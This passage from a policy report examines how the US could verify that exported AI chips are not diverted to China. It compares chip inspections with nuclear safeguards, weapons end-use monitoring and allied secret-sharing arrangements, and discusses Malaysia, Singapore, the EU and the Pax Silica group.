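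Malaysia already has some powers of its own under its 2010 Strategic Trade Act, and in July 2025 the trade ministry added requirements for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips. Johari says he has seen no documents showing that data centre tenants re-exported any, and that "we cannot simply accuse." His officials are checking customs records. A good place to start would be the gap of more than $3 billion between China's recorded server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded exports.

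Singapore has offered cooperation and asked for "trusted access" to American technology in return. Wong said that most of the advanced chips Nvidia records as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips are used there. The government is more worried about chips for local use than about losing the transshipment trade, and Wong said it knows "exactly how they are deployed". If so, Singapore could give BIS a list of the chips used locally to check. On the day Wong spoke, Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements.

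In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Kevin Chen, an analyst at Singapore's RSIS, argues that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on chips at its partners' expense. He also notes that Washington had known about remote access for years.

The European Union has complained more about other US measures than about the November rule. In January 2025 it objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, which put only ten of the EU's 27 members in the top tier, even though goods move freely among all 27. The EU has also built up its own export controls. Since 2025 it has required export licences for chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, which includes the H100, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). On 20 November 2026 it added some less powerful data centre chips.

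These controls avoid part of the consent problem. If a trader in Rotterdam tries to ship H100s to Shanghai without a licence, Dutch customs officers can seize them under European law without an American entering the building. But the EU list covers goods leaving the bloc, so it wouldn't by itself stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Rotterdam.

Japan and South Korea aren't among the five countries with stricter licence terms. Their clearest public commitment is a general one made through Pax Silica.

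### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of governments that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 20 countries and the EU as members in June 2026, including Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, the United Kingdom, Germany, Singapore, Qatar and the Emirates. The list does not include Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which are four of the five countries that BIS considers most prone to diversion.

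Pax Silica members promise very little that anyone could enforce. In the founding declaration, they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their policies to protect sensitive technology, and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not provide for inspections, reporting duties or penalties. Partners get other benefits from joining, such as the UAE being able to fast-track its investments through US security screening, which an Emirati minister said would happen, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026).

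On 15 November 2026 ten members, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed that theft and illicit transfer of AI technology threaten them all, and resolved to set up five working groups. One would deal with AI security and resilience, and another with "supply chain security hubs". Either could draft common inspection rules, but the declaration doesn't require it. The next day BIS announced that exports of advanced chips to Singapore would need licences, treating the country as a diversion risk even though it had signed.

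The closest the group comes to verification is a planned platform called Pax Pass, for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. It would combine faster processing for approved traders with cargo checks. The checks could reveal that a crate has the wrong contents, but not what happens to the goods after they reach a data centre.

### What happens after a failed check

A failed check can have an innocent explanation, so the usual first step is to ask for one. If the operator has lost the paperwork for 40 faulty chips, for example, it can correct its records and show where the chips went. If the explanation doesn't hold up, BIS can act within its own powers, without the host government's help.

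The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can stop deliveries quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes a provision that lets BIS notify suppliers that they need a licence for particular customers or transactions because of the risk of diversion, without first proving a violation. BIS can also withdraw an approved status or put a company on the Entity List.

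Fines depend partly on how the company behaves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *News and Updates* (2026) describes two settlements over older technology. The German company Bosch reported its own illegal shipments to Huawei, worth $72.4 million, and agreed to a penalty of half that amount. The American firm Applied Materials paid $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of its shipments, and agreed to several audits of its export compliance. At that maximum rate, the $510 million of servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme would bring a fine of just over $1 billion. But a shell company in Southeast Asia might be unable to pay, and a foreign court might not collect the fine for BIS.

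Prosecution is even slower, and the host country may refuse to extradite its citizens because it prefers to try them itself for offences under its own law, such as lying to customs.

The US government may also hesitate to punish an ally. Stopping chip sales would hurt American exporters and could disrupt hospitals or banks that had done nothing wrong. The ally may host American troops or provide intelligence. The official who approved the sale may not want to admit a mistake. If BIS found chips missing in the Emirates, it would have to act against a government it had just given easier access to chips as a reward for help in a war.

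Penalties for a whole country are especially blunt because honest operators would bear much of the cost. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the new restrictions could cut Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. In that scenario, data centre operations would be disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction would be postponed.

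If the only available punishment is a complete cut-off, an ally can reasonably guess that Washington won't use it. Smaller penalties are easier to impose and therefore more believable. The two governments could agree on a scale in advance, for example:

| Finding | Response | How the penalty ends |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete records for a few faulty chips | 30 days to correct them | The operator shows how it disposed of the chips |
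| Operator delays a visit | No new chips for that site | Inspectors complete the visit |
| Operator reports a restricted tenant over the limit | Service to the tenant stops; reduced fine | The operator passes extra audits |
| Operator secretly sold 2,000 chips | Loss of approved status, listing and prosecution of those responsible | BIS removes the listing after new owners prove that they have changed the business |
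| Government repeatedly blocks inspectors | Stricter licence terms for the country | The government restores access |

Agreeing on the scale beforehand would also protect the partner, because a single missing rack couldn't become a pretext for cutting off the whole country. BIS would lose some freedom to respond to unusual cases. It could keep an exception for urgent threats, but a broad exception would leave the partner unprotected.

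### Would partners buy from someone else?

CSIS warns that intrusive controls could push partners towards suppliers that seem more neutral. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters partly because they feared US control through the aircraft's software. But CSIS gives no figures for governments or companies that have replaced American AI chips, and the comparison is imperfect because a country that rejects the F-35 can choose among several European fighters, while there are far fewer substitutes for Nvidia's best chips.

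Huawei is the obvious Chinese alternative, but its chips are less capable. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. Output may have grown since, but Megaspeed alone imported 136,000 Nvidia chips. Buyers would also have to rewrite software written for Nvidia's programming tools, retrain engineers and replace servers and networks. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls.

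Buyers' decisions so far offer little support for the warning. G42 removed Chinese equipment to get American chips, and Humain promised not to buy from Huawei, so in the Gulf strict terms drew buyers away from Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with Huawei's AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. Malaysia and Singtel are preparing to comply with the November rule. These are only a few cases, and the rule is less than three weeks old, so companies that plan to switch have had little time to place orders.

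The claim is more plausible over ten years than over one. A government that fears a cut-off can pay for domestic chips even if they are worse, and each new restriction makes that spending easier to defend. The European Commission drew this lesson from the Anthropic order. But that episode involved a sudden loss of access, not inspections, and a partner may object much less to predictable checks than to an unreliable supply.

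Supporters of verification argue that it allows more exports, because a government can approve sales it would otherwise refuse as too risky. It can also save paperwork. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Lennart Heim of RAND explained that Microsoft had needed a licence for every shipment of chips to the Emirates, and that a single approval under the Diffusion Rule would have replaced those licences. Later that year, US officials approved more chips for Microsoft in the Emirates after revising the safeguards.

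Singapore tracked the chips used on its territory and helped BIS inspect Megaspeed, yet its companies now need licences that they didn't need before. Verification leads to more exports only if the supplier's government rewards it. If Washington tightens export terms regardless of the results, partners have less reason to accept the next inspection.

### Approval tied to money or nationality

The United States doesn't base its approvals on security alone. When BIS gave the Emirates easier access in July 2026, it noted that the country had reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI investments with investments in American data centres. Other governments therefore can't tell whether the Emirates qualified because of G42's safeguards, their part in the war or their investments. A poorer country with equally good security might conclude that improving it won't be enough to win approval.

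US officials depend less on the host's consent when a company is American-owned, because American courts can fine a parent company in California and order it to produce documents. This is a better justification for favouring such companies, as BIS does in the five countries with stricter terms and may do with G42.

But a company's nationality doesn't show who rents its chips. In the same ChinaTalk discussion, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and Google. Singtel, by contrast, needs a licence for a platform that mostly serves Singapore's public bodies. An executive at the American operator Digital Realty told The Business Times that her company might have a "better operating advantage".

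This can make inspections harder to arrange. A Singaporean minister who lets American officials into Singtel's data centre helps enforce rules that favour Singtel's American competitors. BIS could remove that objection by giving local companies the same exemption if they accept inspections and report their customers. It would then have evidence from inside the data centre, which American ownership alone doesn't provide.

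## What do older inspection systems teach?

Governments checked sensitive exports on one another's territory long before AI chips existed, and three systems have enough of a record to learn from. Supplier governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an inspection body linked to the United Nations, watch over reactors and their fuel. The US State and Defense departments monitor exported weapons through the Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry programmes. Allies that share military secrets mostly rely on each other's security systems instead of checking each item.

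| | Nuclear material | US weapons | Shared secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Supply agreements with Washington and safeguards agreements with the IAEA | Arms Export Control Act and the terms of each sale | Security agreements between governments, plus licence exemptions for a few allies |
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Weapons, by serial number if they are sensitive | Very little; officials approve people, companies and buildings |
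| Who inspects | IAEA staff | US officials, mostly from embassies | The partner's own security agency |
| How often | More often for material that is closer to a bomb | Yearly for sensitive items, otherwise selected cases | On the partner's schedule, with some visits from the other side |
| After a violation | The IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council, and the supplier can end exports | The State Department investigates, and sales can stop | The partner reports the leak, and the owner can stop sharing |

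### Nuclear supply agreements

An American company can't export a reactor or its fuel until the United States has an agreement with the buyer's government under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine conditions the agreement must normally meet. The buyer promises to guard the material and never to use it for explosives or any other military purpose. It needs American consent to pass anything to a third country, to enrich the uranium, or to reprocess used fuel, which separates out plutonium. If it tests a bomb or ends its IAEA safeguards, the United States can demand everything back.

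These rights also cover nuclear material that the buyer produces with American equipment. The equivalent for chips would be rights over the models that a customer trains on them. The November rule does a little of this, since its licence requirement can apply when a data centre's customer provides models to a restricted company.

Each nuclear shipment still needs its own licence, but the host government makes its promises before any company applies for one. The November rule doesn't require such promises from host governments first. Yet four of the five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of chip diversion (Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand) have section 123 agreements in force, so their governments have already made the kind of commitment for uranium that Washington could seek for chips.

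A supplier country can give consent in advance instead of approving each request. In 1978 Japan needed American approval to send used nuclear fuel to Britain for reprocessing. The two governments handled similar requests one by one until 1988, when a new agreement gave American consent in advance for 30 years. A 2010 US arrangement with India lets India reprocess fuel at two new plants and sets out how US officials can inspect the plants' physical security.

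In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms than American law required. It gave up enrichment and reprocessing and promised to accept wider IAEA inspections before American exports began. A State Department spokesman called this "the gold standard". In return, the United States assured the Emirates that no other country in the Middle East would get better terms. A similar clause in a chip agreement could reassure a government that compares its approvals with its neighbour's.

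The legal penalties are severe. The United States must stop nuclear exports to a country without recognised nuclear weapons if it tests a bomb or seriously violates its safeguards, although the president can waive this requirement. In practice, strategic interests have strongly influenced enforcement. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian reactor that contained American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress tightened the law in 1978, then exempted India from some of its requirements in 2006, when the United States wanted closer ties.

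### How the IAEA keeps count

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site, and the buildings with the designs that the state has submitted, as a tutorial by NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security, explains. The basic calculation is:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

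Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and has 515 kg at the end. Five kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kg, roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. But much of the plutonium is powder or liquid, and a 1% error in measuring the closing stock would also come to about 5 kg, so the gap could be due to theft or measurement error.

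Chips are easier to account for than materials that must be weighed, because they can be counted individually. If the imaginary data centre with 10,000 chips buys 2,000 more and scraps 45, it should have 11,955. A count of 11,900 would leave 55 chips unaccounted for, and weighing error could not explain the gap.

Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms. If both are undisturbed, they can rely on the last measurement instead of measuring everything again at each visit. Seals would suit chips in warehouses, where timing checks don't work. A manufacturer could test a server, crate it and close the crate with a seal that is hard to copy or remove. Brokers can move a sticker using a hair dryer, but they would have had more trouble putting a dummy server into a crate sealed this way.

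Inspection takes relatively few people. According to an undated IAEA brochure, almost 850 people run the safeguards system, and inspectors spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, covering more than 1,300 sites. That is about 11 days per site. At the same rate, a hundred data centres with 10,000 chips each would need around 1,100 days a year, or five or six inspectors who each spend 200 days a year on site.

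### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on material and sites that states had declared. Iraq had declared a research complex at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and inspectors who visited about twice a year found its reactor fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same complex, and engineers were building a larger plant at Tarmiya. This work didn't require diverting any declared fuel, so the fuel inspectors counted still matched Iraq's declarations.

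Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after the country lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers to search. They also found that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had started a rushed project to make a single bomb by extracting highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel it had declared to the IAEA. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the IAEA's failure partly to its heavy reliance on mechanical inspections of known facilities, so they want chip inspections to be one part of a wider system.

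In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. States that accept it also report on places without nuclear material, such as factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can visit sites that the state hasn't declared, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of uranium. On such visits to Iran in 2019 and 2020, the IAEA found uranium particles at three undeclared sites. The agency also now plans its inspections around everything it knows about a country, including satellite images and trade data.

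In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities" in 75 of them. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared. BIS could take similar care by reporting a finding that the licensed chips are present separately from a finding that it has seen no sign of unlicensed ones.

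The wider access that inspectors get under the Additional Protocol still depends on the state's consent. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. In February 2026, after military attacks, it told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). All field inspections in Iran stopped that month because of the war. By June, inspectors had managed one routine visit, to the Bushehr power plant, the IAEA's director general (2026) told its board.

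If chip inspectors visited only licensed data centres, they would repeat the mistake of inspectors in Iraq, who visited only declared nuclear sites, because smugglers take chips to unlicensed sites. The equivalent of an Additional Protocol would give inspectors customs files, electricity records and short-notice access to undeclared warehouses. It would cover only countries that agreed to it, and China, where most smuggled chips seem to end up, is unlikely to agree.

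Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres. Secret sites are hard to detect, and distributed training could let several small ones work together. Advanced chips, by contrast, are made by only a few companies. Nuclear inspectors never had quite this advantage, since many countries have uranium in the ground. But tracking from the factory works best if it starts with the first chip, and several hundred thousand chips may already be unaccounted for.

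### Checks on exported weapons

The Arms Export Control Act requires the US government to monitor weapons after it sells them or approves their sale. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers exports by private companies. Officials check buyers before issuing a licence, before shipment or after delivery. They use a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications for a possible check. The 2022 results below come from Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, and the later ones come from two summaries by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

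| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Checks closed | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | More than a third |
| 2025 | More than 390 | More than 350 | 27% |

These rates don't show how many weapons go astray, because officials don't choose cases at random and a recipient's silence can count against it. The most common problem in 2025 was refusal to cooperate, which occurred in 55 cases. In nine others, officials couldn't confirm that the foreign company existed. BIS would probably rate many such checks "unverified", so the two agencies' figures aren't directly comparable. Even in Europe, home to most of America's treaty allies, 22% of the checks closed in 2025 were unfavourable, down from 41% a year earlier.

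The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to partners. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes two levels of monitoring. Military staff at each embassy must make at least one routine check a quarter, which they do while carrying out other duties. One official noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the partner had passed them to an unauthorised unit. For the most sensitive items, such as night vision devices and certain missiles, staff inspect the storage site and check serial numbers every year. One official told GAO that he always looks at the seals on missile containers and examines the missile for tampering if a seal is broken.

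Neither level reveals much about how weapons are used. GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department had not designed its monitoring to detect weapons used for a forbidden purpose. A missile can pass checks of its serial number and storage site until an army fires it at a forbidden target. Such checks are even less useful for detecting misuse of chips, because a chip stays in its rack after it is misused.

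GAO also found that the State Department often did little with the reports it received. In February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations. Of the 53 still open, the State Department had known about 23 for more than three years. One entry included the serial number of an anti-tank missile that an adversary had obtained, but the official responsible said he had not investigated it. The State Department has reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO looked closely at 12 incidents and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the partners involved while the cases were under investigation.

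Close relations with a partner country can also discourage officials from reporting problems. A Defense Department official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly stored night vision devices for fear of disrupting the relationship.

### Overdue inventories in Ukraine and Israel

By June 2023 the United States and its partners had given Ukraine $1.7 billion worth of weapons in the most sensitive category. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that 59% of them, by value, were overdue for inventory. These weapons weren't necessarily missing, but officials hadn't confirmed them on schedule, which is within 90 days of an item's entry in the database and every 365 days after that.

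The overdue share, counted by item instead of by value, fell from 60% to 12% over the following year. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) credits better American procedures and quarterly inventories by the Ukrainian forces, who could use barcode scanners. The improvement is real, but part of it came from no longer counting weapons that Ukraine had reported as fired, lost or destroyed. American officials had not seen most of these losses themselves, and 421 items that Ukraine had listed as lost, destroyed or used later turned up in its stores.

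Weapons that reached Ukraine through other countries were harder to track. The database had no inventory data for 30% of them, because the State and Defense departments had not agreed who should tell the monitoring offices about each transfer. A chip register would have the same gap if it recorded a chip's first sale to Japan but not its resale to Thailand.

Israel shows that a close and capable partner can also be hard to monitor. In November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the sensitive items there, down from 69% before the war in Gaza (Noury 2025, citing the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel*, 2025). Dayton Daily News instead describes the 44% as the share of items available for inspection. The auditors blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Officials also couldn't track 42 deliveries of more than four million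 munitions, because Israeli forces had already deployed much of the equipment.

### Sharing secrets without counting them

The United States has general security of information agreements with dozens of countries. Each side promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as the owner would, to use them only for the agreed purpose, to ask before passing them on, and to report any leak. Officials can visit to see how the partner's system works, but they don't search its files.

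A company needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified information. Its own government vets the senior managers, examines who owns the company and checks that it can store the material safely. If an American firm wants to send classified drawings to a firm in Tokyo, US officials ask the Japanese government to confirm that the firm is cleared, rather than inspecting the building themselves.

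The United States also clears some foreign-owned companies on its own soil, if American citizens it has approved control the secret work. Under the strictest arrangement, the foreign owner has almost no say in how the company runs. BIS could adapt this arrangement to define what it means for G42 to "become" a US company, which would be more useful than a change in shareholders.

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, extends the same trust to weapons technology. Congress told the State Department to judge whether the two partners' export controls were comparable to America's, and the department decided they were. Since September 2024, approved companies in the three countries have been able to exchange most controlled defence goods without a licence, though the most sensitive technologies are excluded. Australia also made it a crime to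 pass controlled defence goods to unapproved foreigners. Exports that no longer need a licence can still be checked, because under the Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring*, the Blue Lantern monitoring programme covers all exports made under the State Department's arms rules.

Trust of this kind can fail without anyone noticing for years. During the Second World War the United States accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who then worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. He gave its secrets to the Soviet Union and confessed in 1950. Disputes over other matters can also threaten these arrangements. In 2019, weeks after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials, South Korea announced that it would end its information-sharing agreement with Japan, but suspended the decision before it took effect.

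A supplier can withdraw trust from an ally and restore it later. In 1999 the State Department cut back a long-standing licence exemption for Canada after controlled goods had passed through the country to forbidden buyers. It restored much of the exemption two years later, once Canada tightened its own rules.

### What carries over to chips and weights

Uranium and missiles are useful only to someone who holds them, but a customer can rent chips from another continent. Nuclear and arms inspectors therefore don't have much experience checking remote customers, and BIS will have to learn how to do that from banks and cloud companies.

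Nuclear safeguards continue indefinitely because plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years. An AI chip loses much of its value within several years, so a partner could accept inspections that end when the chip is out of date. But this short life also makes slow enforcement more harmful for chips than for nuclear material. If officials took three years to reach a finding on diverted chips, as the State Department has with some weapons, the chips would already have done most of their useful work. Taking them back would not recover the models that their new owner had trained.

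Counting doesn't help with model weights, because nothing goes missing when someone copies a file. Weights are much more like classified documents, which officials protect by controlling who can read them. But unlike a spy who learns a document's contents by reading it, an engineer can work with a model for years without being able to reproduce it. Sealed devices would therefore make it possible to let a partner use a model but not copy it.

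| Practice | Chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts by serial number | Works well if the list is complete | Works for authorised copies and keys, but can't reveal a theft |
| Seals and cameras | Useful, especially in warehouses | Useful for rooms and disks, but not against theft over a network |
| Consent before transfer | Carries over, and should include large rentals | Carries over, and should include modified versions |
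| Right to demand return | Limited, because trained models remain | Almost worthless, because a copy may remain |
| Access to undeclared sites | Carries over if the host agrees | Of little use, because a copy fits on a disk |
| Cleared staff and companies | Helpful for operators and auditors | Essential |
| Reliance on the partner's own system | Reasonable with spot checks | Reasonable only if the partner's own agencies aren't a threat |

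The AUKUS approach could suit chips in countries with strong controls, such as Japan or the Netherlands. The United States would assess each country's system once, approve companies that met a common standard and repeat a small share of that country's checks. Japan and most of western Europe can already buy chips without a licence, so the main benefit for them would be protection against later restrictions.

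### Export checks as a trial for wider agreements

Avellar and Grunewald argue that export checks could also prepare governments for international agreements on AI safety, which would need credible monitoring. Officials would learn which methods work on chips they already have a reason to track, and the work would be useful even if no agreement followed. Scher and Thiergart think good verification could make governments more willing to sign an agreement. Most of the methods they studied need years of research before they can be used, which is a reason to start early.

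Nuclear history provides some evidence that a supplier's checks on its customers can become part of an international system. In its first nuclear supply agreements, in the 1950s, the United States reserved the right to send its own inspectors. During the 1960s it handed this work over to the IAEA country by country, with Japan among the first.

The step from Malaysia to China would be much larger. A Malaysian operator accepts inspections because it wants its next delivery, but the United States would have no such leverage over a rival that makes its own chips. Inspectors would also face a state intelligence service instead of a few brokers. Scher and Thiergart themselves describe a future in which no agreement is needed for a while, because export controls and very strong security around model weights keep the most advanced AI in the United States. Beijing could well see chip checks as a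 way to bring about that future, and distrust any method American officials had developed for that purpose.

An agreement between rivals would also require the United States to let inspectors into its own data centres. As a precedent, President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian nuclear sites to the IAEA, although the treaty then under negotiation would not require nuclear powers to do so. He wanted to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. A similar offer for some American data centres would give engineers somewhere to test inspection methods, and partners could no longer complain that American competitors are exempt from the inspections their own operators face.
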